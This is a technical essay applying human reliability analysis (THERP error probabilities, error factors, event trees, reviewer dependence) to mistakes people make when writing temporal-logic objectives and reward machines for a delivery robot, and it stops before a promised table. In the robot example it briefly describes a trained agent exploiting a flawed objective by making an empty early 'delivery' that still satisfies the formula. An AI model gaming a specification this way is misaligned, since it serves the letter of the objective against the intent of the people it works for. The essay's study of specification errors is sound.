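# Using human reliability analysis to estimate errors in writing formal AI objectives

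## Human error probabilities and formal objectives for AI

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying the errors people may make in a task and estimating the probability of each. It developed around nuclear weapons assembly and nuclear power plants, where the typical subject is an operator who reads a gauge or turns a valve. A person writing a formal objective for an AI system instead states what the system should do in a language with exact mathematical meaning. A learning system can then train against this formal specification as its goal. The person may write the wrong specification, much as an operator may turn the wrong valve, and training will then produce behaviour that fits the specification but not the intention. Risk analysts have estimated the probability of operator errors for sixty years. Whether their methods can give defensible estimates for specification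 errors depends first on what the probabilities mean and what the person has to write.

### Why reactor studies needed numbers for human error

Early human reliability analysis came out of weapons reliability work in the 1950s, according to *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012). In November 1962, Alan Swain of Sandia, the US weapons laboratory, presented the first formal method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), at a Human Factors Society symposium. THERP splits a task into steps and gives each step an error probability. Within a year, Sandia published Swain's monograph *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (1963). For the rest of the decade, Swain's group collected performance data, mainly to support the assembly of nuclear weapons.

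Reactors came next, when the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probabilities and consequences of a major power plant accident (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The study appeared in 1975 as report WASH-1400. It relied on fault trees, diagrams that trace a large failure back to combinations of small ones, each with its own probability.

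An analyst cannot evaluate a fault tree that has a blank in it, and many of the boxes in a reactor's tree are things people do. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), give a small example. Operators must isolate one reactor system from another. They fail if they do not restore signal power (probability 0.01), or do not restore power to the control circuits (0.01), or leave both of two valves open (0.01 for the first and 0.5 for the second, presumably because someone who misses one valve will often miss its neighbour). The analyst multiplies where both failures must happen and adds where either is enough, which for small probabilities is a good approximation:

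0.01 + 0.01 + (0.01 × 0.5) = 0.025

Each term in that sum represents a human act. Leaving these acts out would amount to setting their terms to zero, which is a strong claim about people. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, complained that many safety studies still left out human acts or made unrealistic assumptions instead.

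*The Reactor Safety Study*, a short official history by the NRC's historian, Wellock, also contains a warning about overconfidence. The WASH-1400 team had little data, yet its executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with an assurance that hid their uncertainty. A review committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the commission disowned the summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. A small loss of coolant and operator error both contributed to it, and WASH-1400 had named both kinds of event as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Risk assessment and HRA then returned to favour. The final edition of the THERP handbook, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, came out in 1983 as a working tool for such assessments.

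People often justify HRA by citing the share of accidents that human error causes. *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) cites nuclear industry data in which human performance problems accounted for 51% of 180 significant events in 1983 and 1984, and a general range of 60 to 90% of system failures across industries. These shares depend on what counts as human error. The same overview notes that the 51% would be higher if it included design deficiencies and badly made equipment, which also result from human work. More importantly, the denominator is the number of failures, not the number of times people did the task, so these shares don't measure how often a person who does the task will fail.

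### What a human error probability counts

The quantity with the right denominator is the human error probability (HEP). Swain and Guttmann define it for a given task and a given type of error:

HEP = number of errors of that type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

A human error probability (HEP) of 0.003 means three errors in a thousand opportunities. It is normally a probability per demand, meaning each time the task comes up. An analyst who wants a figure per hour or per year also needs to know how often the task arises. For someone writing a specification, the opportunity might be a clause, a symbol or a whole document, and 0.003 means something quite different in each case.

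The numerator also needs a definition of error. Swain and Guttmann define an error as an action outside a limit of acceptability set by the system, whether or not the person is to blame. They exclude sabotage but include deliberate departures from a procedure by an operator who believes another way is better. By that standard, an author who drops a clause because it looks redundant has made an error if the system turns out to need it.

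Ideally, an analyst calculates a human error probability (HEP) by counting errors. Where there are no counts, the handbook allows an estimate from a task that requires similar behaviour. Two machines that look different may require the same reading, choosing and checking from the user. If there is no suitable task to compare, the analyst relies on judgement. Most of the handbook's own values came from similar tasks or judgement, which the handbook calls "a regrettable state of affairs". *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limitations. Anyone who applies a reactor value to writing formulas is estimating from a similar task, and needs to justify the claim that the behaviour is similar.

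### From a table value to a distribution

A nominal HEP is the value in the table before any adjustment for local conditions, but it already assumes certain conditions. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, list those assumed in the THERP tables: the plant is running normally, stress is at its optimal level, nobody needs protective clothing, lighting and noise are tolerable, and staff are qualified and have at least six months in the job.

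When the real situation differs, the analyst adjusts the value for performance shaping factors, the conditions that make an error more or less likely. Kelly and Boring divide these into internal factors, such as skill and attitude, and external ones, such as noise or the layout of controls. In the simplest treatment, each factor multiplies the HEP. Bell and Swain give the example of an operator who, acting on spoken instructions during an emergency, may forget to verify a valve's position. The nominal HEP is 0.01. Moderately high stress doubles it to 0.02, and protective clothing, which is hot and isolating, doubles it again to 0.04. They call the result conservative and acknowledge that some analysts might consider it unreasonably conservative.

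THERP uses an error factor (EF) to express the uncertainty in an HEP as a range. It treats the table value as the median of a probability distribution for the HEP. Dividing the median by the EF gives the 5th percentile, and multiplying by the EF gives the 95th. In the valve example, Bell and Swain raise the HEP and also raise the EF from 3 to 5, because unusual conditions make error more likely and the estimate less certain.

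The distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the HEP follows the familiar bell curve, with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. The median of the HEP is then exp(μ). On a bell curve the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the 95th percentile of the HEP is exp(μ + 1.645σ). Dividing this by the median leaves EF = exp(1.645σ), the relation that Britton, Al Hassan and Ring list in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a paper on risk estimates for spaceflight. Solved for the standard deviation, it reads:

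σ = ln(EF) / 1.645

If a human error probability (HEP) has a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.003 and an error factor (EF) of 5, then σ = ln(5) / 1.645 = 1.609 / 1.645 ≈ 0.978. The 5th percentile is 0.003 / 5 = 0.0006 and the 95th is 0.003 × 5 = 0.015, so the 90% range runs from 6 to 150 errors per 10,000 opportunities. The probability that the HEP is above 1 in 100 is about 11%.

A lognormal curve has a long right tail, so its mean is higher than its median. The mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), here 0.003 × 1.61 ≈ 0.0048. The difference matters when one analyst takes a quoted figure as a median and another takes it as a mean. Britton and colleagues give the example of a failure rate of 50 per million hours with an EF of 9. If 50 is the mean, the median is about 20, but if 50 is the median, the mean is 122. They recommend fixing the median, because if the mean is fixed instead,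 a larger EF shifts most of the curve downwards and greater uncertainty makes the component look safer.

Bell and Swain say that the range's bounds rest on subjective judgement and are not statistical confidence limits. The bounds' symmetry is also partly a convention. The 1980 draft of the handbook illustrated its notation with an HEP of 0.01 and bounds of 0.002 and 0.02. The lower bound is a factor of five below the HEP and the upper bound is a factor of two above it, so no single error factor can produce both.

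### Objectives for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials it learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to maximize the expected total reward. In the simplest setup, a programmer writes the reward directly as a function of the current situation and action. This becomes awkward when steps must be done in a particular order or a condition must hold throughout the task, because the right reward then depends on what happened earlier.

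Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, handles such tasks directly. An LTL formula starts from propositions, statements that are either true or false at each step, such as "the battery is low". A run of the agent yields a trace: for every step, the set of propositions true at that step. The formula then divides all possible traces into those that satisfy it and those that do not. It uses the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), plus operators that refer to time:

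| Operator | Name | Holds at a step when |
|---|---|---|
| F φ | eventually | φ holds at that step or some later one |
| G φ | always | φ holds at that step and every later one |
| X φ | next | φ holds at the following step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that |

To train an agent on a formula, software usually translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the trace step by step and tracks which parts of the task remain. The automaton runs alongside the environment and generates the reward. The goal of training is a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula.

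Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. The author of a reward machine writes the state machine directly. It has a finite set of states, including a start state, and specifies the next state and the reward for each state and each set of true propositions. For a task of fetching and then delivering an item, the start state means "nothing collected yet". Collecting the item moves the machine to a second state with no reward, and delivering it from there ends the task with a reward of 1. Anyone who can draw a flow chart can draw a reward machine. Formulas and reward machines both depend on a labelling function, the code that decides from sensor readings which propositions are true. If a proposition is badly defined, the objective is bad even when the formula is otherwise correct.

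With either notation, the learning algorithm has access only to the text and the labels, not to the author's intent. Training therefore does not distinguish between two policies that score equally, even if the author would judge them very differently. If the unwanted policy scores slightly higher, perhaps because it is quicker, training favours it. A model checker can prove that a system satisfies a formula, but not that the formula is the right one. An authoring error is a difference between the intended behaviour and the specified behaviour that the writer introduced.

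### A delivery robot in eight items

Suppose a building manager wants a robot to collect a parcel and then deliver it. It must never enter the stairwell, and it should recharge when its battery is low. A competent author might write:

F(p ∧ F d) ∧ G ¬s ∧ G(b → F c)

The specification has eight items to get right, five definitions and three clauses.

| Item | Intended meaning |
|---|---|
| p | the robot collects the parcel |
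| d | the robot performs the delivery action at the address |
| s | the robot is in the stairwell |
| c | the robot is recharging |
| b | the battery is low |
| F(p ∧ F d) | collect the parcel, then deliver it |
| G ¬s | never enter the stairwell |
| G(b → F c) | whenever the battery is low, recharge |

The definitions are less trivial than they look. Someone must decide whether the landing belongs to the stairwell and at what charge a battery counts as low. Even if all five definitions are right, the formula differs from the likely intention in two places.

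The first concerns order. F(p ∧ F d) requires a collection with a delivery action at the same step or later, but it also allows an earlier delivery action. A robot could stop at the address with an empty hold, open its hatch, tell the customer that the parcel has arrived, and only then collect and deliver it, and it would still satisfy the clause. If the route to the depot passes the address, nothing in the objective discourages this. The reward machine sketched above may well have the same flaw, because a delivery action in the first state leaves the machine in that state unless the author penalises it. In LTL, adding the clause ¬d U p fixes the problem by ruling out any delivery action before the first collection.

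The other gap is about time. F c means that charging happens at some point, so the robot may run on a low battery for ten steps or ten thousand first. In a realistic simulator, the agent would learn to charge before the battery went flat, because a stopped robot could never charge and the clause would fail. That deadline would come from the simulator's physics rather than the specification, and a simulator with a crude battery model might not impose one. Testing will not readily expose the gap, because the robot may still charge after the log ends, so no finite log can violate the clause. By contrast, a single step inside the stairwell permanently violates the stairwell clause. If the specification is to limit the delay, its author has to choose the limit. For instance, G(b → (c ∨ X c ∨ X X c)) requires charging within two steps. In a reward machine, the author would more likely penalize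 each step with a low battery, and would then have to choose the size of the penalty.

Neither gap looks like a writing slip. A careful person might have meant to write every symbol, and the formula sounds much like the manager's request when read aloud. The manager might not mind an early stop at the address, in which case the first gap is not an error.

People who might want a probability for such mistakes need different kinds of estimate. An analyst assessing the risk of a whole fleet has a box in a fault tree marked "objective does not match intention" and needs an absolute value for it, though Kelly and Boring describe first entering 0.5 to see whether the total risk changes enough to justify a finer estimate. A team deciding whether to pay for a second reader needs only the ratio of the error probability with the reader to the probability without. That use is closer to what Swain and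 Guttmann claimed for their own figures, which they thought adequate for judging the relative merits of different arrangements within a plant and for rough comparisons among plants. What probability should anyone assign to a competent author getting these eight items wrong, and which of these people could use it?

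## Dividing specification writing into tasks and defining an error

Before assigning error probabilities to the robot's eight items, an analyst has to list what the author does and define what counts as an error. Human reliability analysts call this list a task analysis. Bell and Swain define a task as activity that the operator sees as a unit, or that is required as a whole for the system to reach part of its goal. The analyst breaks each task into steps and records them in a table with the equipment, the required action, the cue that shows whether it worked, and the likely errors. An error of omission is leaving something out, and an error of commission is doing it incorrectly, such as choosing the wrong switch or turning the right one the wrong way.

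### A task table for the robot's specification

Bell and Swain's worked example is the response to a small leak of reactor coolant. In one step, the operators read a pressure chart, read a temperature display and adjust heaters to keep both values within a curve. Bell and Swain count only one possible omission in this step, because an operator who forgot any part of it would have forgotten all of it. But they count misreading the chart, the display and the curve as separate errors of commission.

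The analyst learns such details in a talk-through, an interview that continues until the analyst could do the task, or at least fully follow someone doing it. At the plant in the example, "verify" a valve meant check it and correct it if necessary. An analyst who assumed the everyday meaning would have left the correction out of the table. The building manager's request that the robot "should recharge when its battery is low" needs the same questioning.

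Specification writing has no standard table. The seven steps below are one reasonable breakdown, with errors that the robot's author might make.

| Step | Possible omission | Possible commission |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the intent | never ask whether the robot may stop at the address early | assume that charging can wait until after the delivery |
| State it as requirements | leave out recharging | write "avoid the stairwell if possible" for "never enter it" |
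| Choose propositions | have no proposition for "recharging" | use "at the address" where the task needs "delivers at the address" |
| Define how sensor data make each one true | say nothing about the landing | make "battery low" true above 20% charge instead of below |
| Write the clauses | leave out ¬d U p, the ban on delivering before collecting | write F ¬s instead of G ¬s |
| Combine them | lose the recharging clause while copying | join the clauses with ∨ (or) instead of ∧ (and) |
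| Check the result | never try a trace in which delivery comes first | try it and accept the wrong answer |

The count of eight items covers only the definitions and the clauses, so it excludes the error of writing ∨ between clauses. If ∨ joins all the clauses, a robot that stands still outside the stairwell satisfies the whole formula. An author who forgets about recharging will leave out b, c and the clause that uses them. This is one omission by Bell and Swain's rule, but three errors if each item is counted.

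Bell and Swain seldom consider acts outside the procedure, such as flipping a switch that nobody mentioned. Leaving out these acts suits a control panel better than a formula, because every clause joined with ∧ narrows what the robot may do. One unrequested clause, for example G ¬b (the battery is never low), could make a long delivery impossible.

The steps in a reactor procedure also have an order, which writing often lacks. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) draws on studies of writers, who choose each word while keeping in mind the plan for the paragraph and the whole document. Panko thinks spreadsheet developers face the same mental demands. Someone writing a specification may notice halfway through the recharging clause that nobody has defined a low battery, go back to define it, and forget about the stairwell.

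The error columns depend on the analyst's ability to foresee errors, which even experienced developers may fail to do. Huang and Strigini (2023), in *HEDF*, asked four analysts to predict the defects in a small program from its written requirements alone. In a contest, 55 students had written the program, which draws nested copies of a Chinese character. Three of the analysts had four years of experience in software development and made more than five predictions each, but no student had made any of the predicted errors. The fourth, a professor with twenty years of consulting on software quality, got three right. After a 75-minute training session on common patterns of human error, each analyst predicted three or four new defects that students had introduced. This was one small task, and Huang, who gave the training, had analysed it before, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

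One pattern in the training was the post-completion error, in which a person reaches the main goal and forgets a later step, such as taking their bank card back from a cash machine. The contest required a blank line after the drawing, and 23 of the 55 students left it out. Checking a specification also comes after the main goal, since the formula already exists.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Omission and commission describe an error's visible form, while other classifications sort errors by cause. Bolton, an engineer at the University at Buffalo, points out that the leading classifications of the two types are incompatible and that neither builds on task analysis. An analyst who wants to use both has to combine them by hand.

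The most familiar classification of errors is by the psychologist James Reason, who sorts them by cause. In a slip, the plan is right but an action goes wrong, usually through inattention. In a lapse, memory fails. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong. *Technical Dimensions of Programming Systems* (2023) gives programming examples: a typo is a slip, a wrongly remembered method name is a lapse, and a badly designed algorithm is a mistake.

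Jens Rasmussen, who studied experienced electricians as they looked for faults, instead classified the kind of thinking involved. Skill-based performance runs automatically once the person has formed an intention, as when a programmer types a string. In rule-based performance, the person recognises a familiar problem and applies a stored rule. In knowledge-based performance, no rule fits and the person has to reason out what to do. Nagaria and Hall, in *How Software Developers Mitigate their Errors when Developing Code*, combine the two schemes by placing slips and lapses at the skill-based level and mistakes at the other two. The boundaries are not quite settled, since Xiao and colleagues group lapses with mistakes as failures of planning.

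Suppose the robot's author knows the operators well but types F ¬s instead of G ¬s. This is a slip and an error of commission. The clause now requires only that the robot be outside the stairwell at some point, which is already true if it starts in the lobby.

Another author agrees with the manager on recharging, but answers the telephone after writing the stairwell clause and forgets to write the recharging clause. This error is both a lapse and an omission. Nagaria and Hall include "omission following interruption" among the eight types of skill-based error that they discussed with 27 professional developers.

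A third author takes "eventually" to mean "soon" and writes G(b → F c), believing that it sets a deadline. This is a rule-based mistake if the author has learned G(a → F b) as the standard pattern for "whenever a, then b" and applies it where the length of the delay matters. It is a knowledge-based mistake if the author is new to temporal logic and has worked out the meaning of F from the English word.

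The robot formula's other gap is that it allows an early delivery, and describing this error requires both classifications. Its visible form is an omission, because ¬d U p is missing. If the author never thought of an early delivery, the cause was a mistake, since the plan was incomplete, rather than a failure of memory.

The cause of an error affects how likely its author is to notice it. Panko reports a study by Carl Martin Allwood of students solving mathematical problems, who made 327 errors in total. They spontaneously caught 83% of their errors of execution, such as wrong calculations, but only 48% of one kind of reasoning error and 25% of another. They caught none of the steps they had skipped, so skipped steps were 9% of the errors made but 29% of those that remained at the end. If people who write specifications are similar, forgotten clauses will make up a larger share of the errors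 in finished work than of the errors made while writing. Software will not help much. It can reject an undefined proposition, but it accepts both F ¬s and G ¬s because both are legal formulas.

Someone who has only the finished formula often can't tell what caused an error. In one of Panko's spreadsheet experiments, three participants added expenses to revenues instead of subtracting them. One researcher called this a logic error, the other called it mechanical, and they had to discuss it. An F in place of a G is just as ambiguous. *Rule-Based Error Classification for Analyzing Differences in Frequent Errors* (2023), which compares 95,631 pairs of wrong and corrected programs, gives another reason for caution. It attributes novices' errors on introductory problems to missing knowledge, but experts' errors on the same problems to careless reading or an unfamiliar approach. Panko doubts that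 anyone can separate rule-based from knowledge-based errors in finished work, because Rasmussen's scheme came from watching people as they worked. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) adds that researchers would first have to test whether they can reliably tell even slips, lapses and mistakes apart in finished spreadsheets.

According to Bell and Swain, most of the values in the THERP tables are for rule-based actions, and they found relatively little information on errors of interpretation or decision. It is therefore hard for an analyst to judge whether a table value applies to an error without knowing which kind of thinking produced it.

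Software researchers have already classified some of the errors that occur in the early steps. *Development of a Human Error Taxonomy for Software Requirements* (Anu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) reviews the literature on requirements errors and adds detailed classes under slips, lapses and mistakes. In *Human Error Management in Requirements Engineering*, Mahaju, Carver and Bradshaw (2023) give typical cases, including wrong assumptions, missing information and misunderstandings between engineer and customer. They consider an earlier taxonomy by Walia and Carver weaker because it lacked a strong theory of human error. For errors in writing the clauses, *Human Factors in Software Reliability Engineering* (Spichkova, Liu and colleagues, 2015) mentions two typical faults in logical expressions, a wrong operator and a missing term. An analyst can use these lists as prompts when filling in the task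 table, but the lists don't include probabilities.

### Errors per item and per specification

Suppose 100 authors each write the robot's eight items, and 40 of the 800 items are wrong. The 40 errors fall in 25 specifications. The HEP is then 40/800 = 5% per item, or 25/100 = 25% per specification. If each item had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the share of specifications with at least one error would be:

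1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

Scattering 40 errors at random over the 800 items would make about 34 specifications faulty, give or take two. Only 25 were faulty, so the errors cluster, and chance is a poor explanation for this. Differences in difficulty between items do not explain it either, because they would spread the errors over more specifications. In the extreme case, all 40 errors are on the same item, so 40 authors each make one and 40 specifications are faulty.

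The cause must lie within the specifications. Some authors may be worse at the task than others. Mahaju and colleagues describe a study in which people who found more errors while inspecting requirements later made fewer when writing their own, which suggests that such differences persist. Alternatively, one error may affect several items. An author who forgets about recharging omits three items, and one who misunderstands F may get two clauses wrong.

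Converting one rate into the other by assuming independence gives a wrong answer in both directions. A rate of 5% per item converts to 34% per specification instead of 25%, and a rate of 25% per specification converts to 1 − 0.75^(1/8) ≈ 3.5% per item instead of 5%. The analyst with a fleet of robots needs the rate per specification, since one wrong clause may be enough to cause harm. A team that wants to know which clauses to recheck needs rates for individual items.

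The error rate for the students' programs depends heavily on the unit chosen. A code inspector found 22 different defects, which occurred 70 times in total when each was counted once per student, or 1.3 defects per student. Fifteen students never submitted a program that the contest's automatic judge accepted, a failure rate of 27% per program. The error rate for the missing blank line alone was 42%. Dividing the 70 occurrences by 22 × 55 opportunities (22 defects for each of 55 students) gives 5.8%, but this figure is hard to defend because the 22 defects are only the ones that somebody made. Adding other possible defects to the list would lower the rate even though the students' code stayed the same.

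These figures also reflect errors at different stages of writing. The inspector counted defects in every version a student submitted, including those the student later fixed, while the 27% refers to students who never got a version accepted. Panko cites experiments in which people made errors in about 10% of spreadsheet formulas as they entered them but had corrected at least half by the time they finished a draft. An error rate for specifications therefore needs a stated point at which errors are counted, such as when the author hands over the text.

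### What counts as correct

Panko notes that identifying an error requires an external standard, either general agreement or a definitive test. For a specification, the standard might be a reference formula written by an expert, the author's own account of what the specification should mean, or the behaviour of the trained agent.

Comparison with a reference formula gives the most repeatable verdict, provided the judge compares meaning rather than text. For example, ¬F s allows the same traces as G ¬s, and software can check such equivalences. If the expert's version of the robot formula includes ¬d U p, the original fails because it accepts a trace with an early delivery. If the author says an early stop at the address is fine, the original passes when judged by stated intent. It will probably also pass when judged by behaviour, as long as the quickest way to the depot does not go past the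 address.

A robot can behave correctly even when its formula contains a plain error. If the stairwell is out of the way, a robot trained on F ¬s may never enter it, and testers will find nothing wrong until someone blocks the corridor. Writing F ¬s is still an error under Bell and Swain's criterion, which counts an act as an error if it has at least the potential to make some desired event or condition less likely. Conversely, a robot may misbehave under a perfect formula because its training ended too early, which is not the author's error.

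Some faults do no harm until conditions change. Panko gives the example of typing a number directly into a spreadsheet formula instead of a reference to another cell. The result is right at first, but in one study students who did this made more errors when they later had to change their assumptions. Similarly, a clause that requires charging within two steps may be right when a step lasts a minute but wrong after someone shortens the step to a second.

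For authoring errors, intent is the proper standard, and the other two are substitutes for it. The analyst still has to decide whose intent counts. If the manager objects to early stops and the author never asked, the formula matches the author's intent but not the manager's. An analyst assessing a fleet should count that as an error in settling the intent. A researcher cannot observe this error in a study that gives participants a finished English sentence and a set of defined propositions, then marks their formulas against a reference. The resulting error rate covers writing and combining the clauses, but none of the earlier tasks.

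## Taking probabilities from THERP and crediting reviewers

After listing the possible errors in the robot's specification and choosing a standard of correctness, an analyst must assign each error a probability. THERP is the obvious first source because its handbook has a table for people who prepare written material, another for people who check it, and equations for checkers who are not independent of the author.

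### From task list to event tree

In the 1980 draft of the handbook, Swain and Guttmann set out ten steps. In the first four, the analyst describes the system's goals, the situation, the staff and their tasks. The fifth is to look for features of the work that make errors likely. The analyst doesn't estimate the probability of each error until the sixth step. The next two steps are to estimate how likely it is that nobody will correct the error, and what an uncorrected error would do. Finally, the analyst proposes changes to the system and repeats the analysis with those changes. These last steps suit the finished handbook's second stated purpose, which was to help plants recognise and improve equipment, practices and written procedures that make errors likely.

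To combine the probabilities, the analyst draws an event tree, which forks at each act into a success branch and a failure branch. Unlike a fault tree, it follows the order in which people do the work. According to Hanover College's *Calculation of Human Error Probability*, every probability after the first fork is conditional on the previous action, and the overall error probability is the sum of the failure probabilities at the bottom of the tree.

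Suppose the robot's author gets the stairwell clause wrong with probability 0.006, and a reviewer misses a wrong clause with probability 0.1. The tree for this clause has three endings:

| Ending | Probability |
|---|---|
| The author writes the clause correctly | 0.994 |
| The author gets it wrong and the reviewer catches it | 0.006 × 0.9 = 0.0054 |
| The author gets it wrong and the reviewer misses it | 0.006 × 0.1 = 0.0006 |

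Only the last ending is a failure. The middle one is a recovery, because someone corrects the error before it has an effect. The analyst extends each of the two good endings with the same forks for the next item, and continues until the specification is complete.

In Bell and Swain's procedure, the analyst first assigns nominal HEPs to the tree, then adjusts them for performance shaping factors, assesses dependence between acts, and credits recovery. Finally, the analyst runs a sensitivity analysis, varying the doubtful values to see which ones change the result.

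### Where the table values came from

THERP is older than most of its error probabilities. Swain (1963) presented it as an extension of L. W. Rook's quantitative approach to reducing errors in industrial production. *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978) describes two years of work by Swain and Guttmann to expand the human error analyses in WASH-1400. Swain calls the figures "derived data" and says they represent generic human error probabilities, meaning that most of them do not come from counting errors in the task itself.

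The 1980 draft sorts its sources into nuclear plants, plant simulators, process industries, industrial and military data, field studies, experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. Measurements were sparse, and most dated from the 1960s and came from outside nuclear power, so applying them to plant tasks required judgement. The share of judgement is hard to express as a percentage because one entry can combine a laboratory result with an opinion about how far plant conditions differ from those in the laboratory.

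For written material, the share was probably large. The draft's chapter on data has sections on using displays, recording readings, operating valves and using manual controls, and a short comment on errors of judgement. It has no section on writing procedures. Swain and Guttmann considered procedure writers elsewhere in the draft, including their qualifications and the accuracy of their original instructions, but the values for these writers presumably rest on analogy and judgement.

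### The entries closest to specification writing

The final edition of the handbook has three tables that an analyst might try for the robot's specification, plus a default value for errors that no table covers. The entries below are from Swain and Guttmann.

| Place in the handbook | What the entry describes | Nominal HEP | EF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 20-5 | Leaving a step or important instruction out of a written procedure | 0.003 per item | 5 |
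| Table 20-5 | Writing an item incorrectly in a procedure | 0.003 per item | 5 |
| Page 20-13 | An error of omission or commission that no table covers | 0.003 | – |
| Table 20-3 | A control-room team fails to diagnose an abnormal event within 10 minutes | 0.1 | 10 |
| Table 20-3 | The same, within 30 minutes | 0.001 | 10 |
| Table 20-22 | A checker with written materials misses an error in routine work | 0.1 | 5 |
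| Table 20-22 | The same, without written materials | 0.2 | 5 |
| Table 20-22 | A checker misses an error in a special one-off check, with something to alert them | 0.05 | 5 |

The edition matters because the table numbers changed. In the 1980 draft, Table 20-5 covers reading quantities from displays and Table 20-22 covers failures of administrative control. An analyst who looks up these table numbers in the draft will get probabilities for different tasks.

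Table 20-5 is the closest match. An engineer writing the procedure for restoring a set of valves after maintenance may know which valves are involved and what position each should be in, but still leave one out or write "open" where the valve should be closed. A specification author who forgets the recharging clause, or types F ¬s instead of G ¬s, makes much the same error. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory thought the resemblance was close enough to apply THERP to software requirements.

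Writing a formula no longer resembles the tasks in the table when the author doesn't know what to write. Swain and Guttmann limit the table to simple reading and writing errors, and exclude writers who supply incomplete or misleading technical information. An author who thinks that "eventually" means "soon" supplies misleading information, even if they type exactly the formula they intended. So does an author who never considers that the robot might deliver before it collects. Both gaps in the robot's formula therefore fall outside the table.

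Table 20-3 is a doubtful way to fill this gap, although it deals with thinking. It gives the probability that a control-room team, alerted by alarms that something is wrong, has not worked out what it is after a given time. The 1980 draft had no such table, and the values in the final edition come from a consensus of specialists, not from counted errors. They fall from 0.1 at ten minutes to 0.0001 at an hour and 0.00001 at about a day.

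For a specification author with a full day to write, the last of these values would mean a 1 in 100,000 chance of misunderstanding the task, which nobody who has worked with requirements would believe. The values fall over time because a plant in trouble keeps producing signals, more people arrive, and instrument readings soon conflict with a wrong diagnosis. An author who misunderstands F gets no such signals, and the formula still looks right to them after a week.

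When no table fits, the handbook allows a default of 0.003 for a general error of omission or commission. The figure goes back at least to WASH-1400, which used it for acts such as misreading a label and choosing the wrong switch. An analyst who rejects Table 20-5 after deciding that writing a formula is nothing like writing a valve procedure will get the same 0.003 from the default. The default contains no information about formulas, so this agreement doesn't confirm the table's value. When the handbook has no value, O'Reilly's *Quantifying Human Error Probability (HEP)*, a textbook chapter, recommends consulting historical data on similar activities, experienced analysts, simulations of the task, or published risk assessments. It also requires the analyst to record the source of each value, so that a later reader can tell a default from a measurement.

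The checking entries in Table 20-22 cover verifying valves and switches, but also checking written lists and procedures for accuracy. The lower miss rate for a checker with written materials makes sense, because the checker can compare each item with something. For the robot, the written material would be the manager's request. A reviewer can use it to see that recharging is missing from the formula, but not to find anything the manager forgot to mention.

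The same table has a value of 0.01 for checks that require active participation, such as taking a special measurement. A reviewer who runs the formula on example traces also participates actively, but has to decide whether the manager would accept each trace, whereas a measurement has a known correct result. The 0.01 value would be easier to defend for a narrow check, such as whether the formula rejects every trace in which the robot enters the stairwell.

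### An estimate for the robot's specification

The author can leave out any of the eight items or write it incorrectly, each with probability 0.003, so the HEP per item is about 0.006. If errors on different items are independent, the probability of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − 0.006)⁸ ≈ 0.047

About one specification in 21 would therefore contain an error when the author hands it over. If a reviewer then misses 10% of the errors, the HEP per item falls to 0.0006, and the probability for the whole specification falls to:

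1 − (1 − 0.0006)⁸ ≈ 0.005

That is about one specification in 200. The estimate required three table entries and a little arithmetic, and this simplicity is a large part of THERP's appeal.

The result doesn't depend much on how the analyst counts omissions. Under Bell and Swain's rule, a forgotten requirement counts as one omission. The robot has three requirements (deliver the parcel, avoid the stairwell, recharge), so there are three chances of omission and eight of commission. The probability before review is then 1 − 0.997¹¹, or 3.3%.

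Adjusting for the author's experience makes a larger difference. The handbook doubles the HEP for novices on tasks that call for continual decisions rather than step-by-step action, even when stress is optimal. An author new to temporal logic would fit that description. Doubling the HEP per item to 0.012 gives a 9.2% chance of an error in the specification before review.

The error factor makes an even larger difference. If both entries in Table 20-5 are at the lower bound of their range, 0.0006, the probability that the specification contains an error before review is about 1%. If both are at the upper bound, 0.015, it is about 22%. The checker's 0.1 probability of missing an error also has an error factor of 5, so the reviewer might miss from 2% to 50% of the errors.

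The 4.7% estimate uses the table's values, which are medians, and medians of skewed distributions do not add up to the median of the total. Means do add, so an analyst estimating the expected number of faulty specifications in a large fleet should use them instead. Replacing the median of 0.003 with the mean of 0.0048 raises the estimate before review to roughly 7%.

All these variants estimate only how often a person who knows what to write will fail to write it. They do not include the probability that the author misunderstands an operator or the manager's wishes. An analyst who reports 4.7% as the probability that "the objective does not match the intention" has implicitly set the probability of those misunderstandings to zero.

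### How dependence limits a reviewer's value

The figure of 0.5% after review also assumes that the reviewer misses one error in ten, regardless of what the error is or who made it. In THERP's terms, this is zero dependence between author and reviewer. According to Kelly and Boring, the first technique to account for dependence between operators or tasks dates from 1967. Swain and Guttmann treat dependence as a continuum, mark five points on it, and give an equation at each point for the probability that one act fails given that the previous act has failed.

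In the equations, N is the probability that the second act would fail if it were independent of the first. For a reviewer, N is the fraction of errors they would miss if they and the author had nothing relevant in common. The table applies each equation to the robot's specification, with N = 0.1 and an HEP of 0.006 per item before review.

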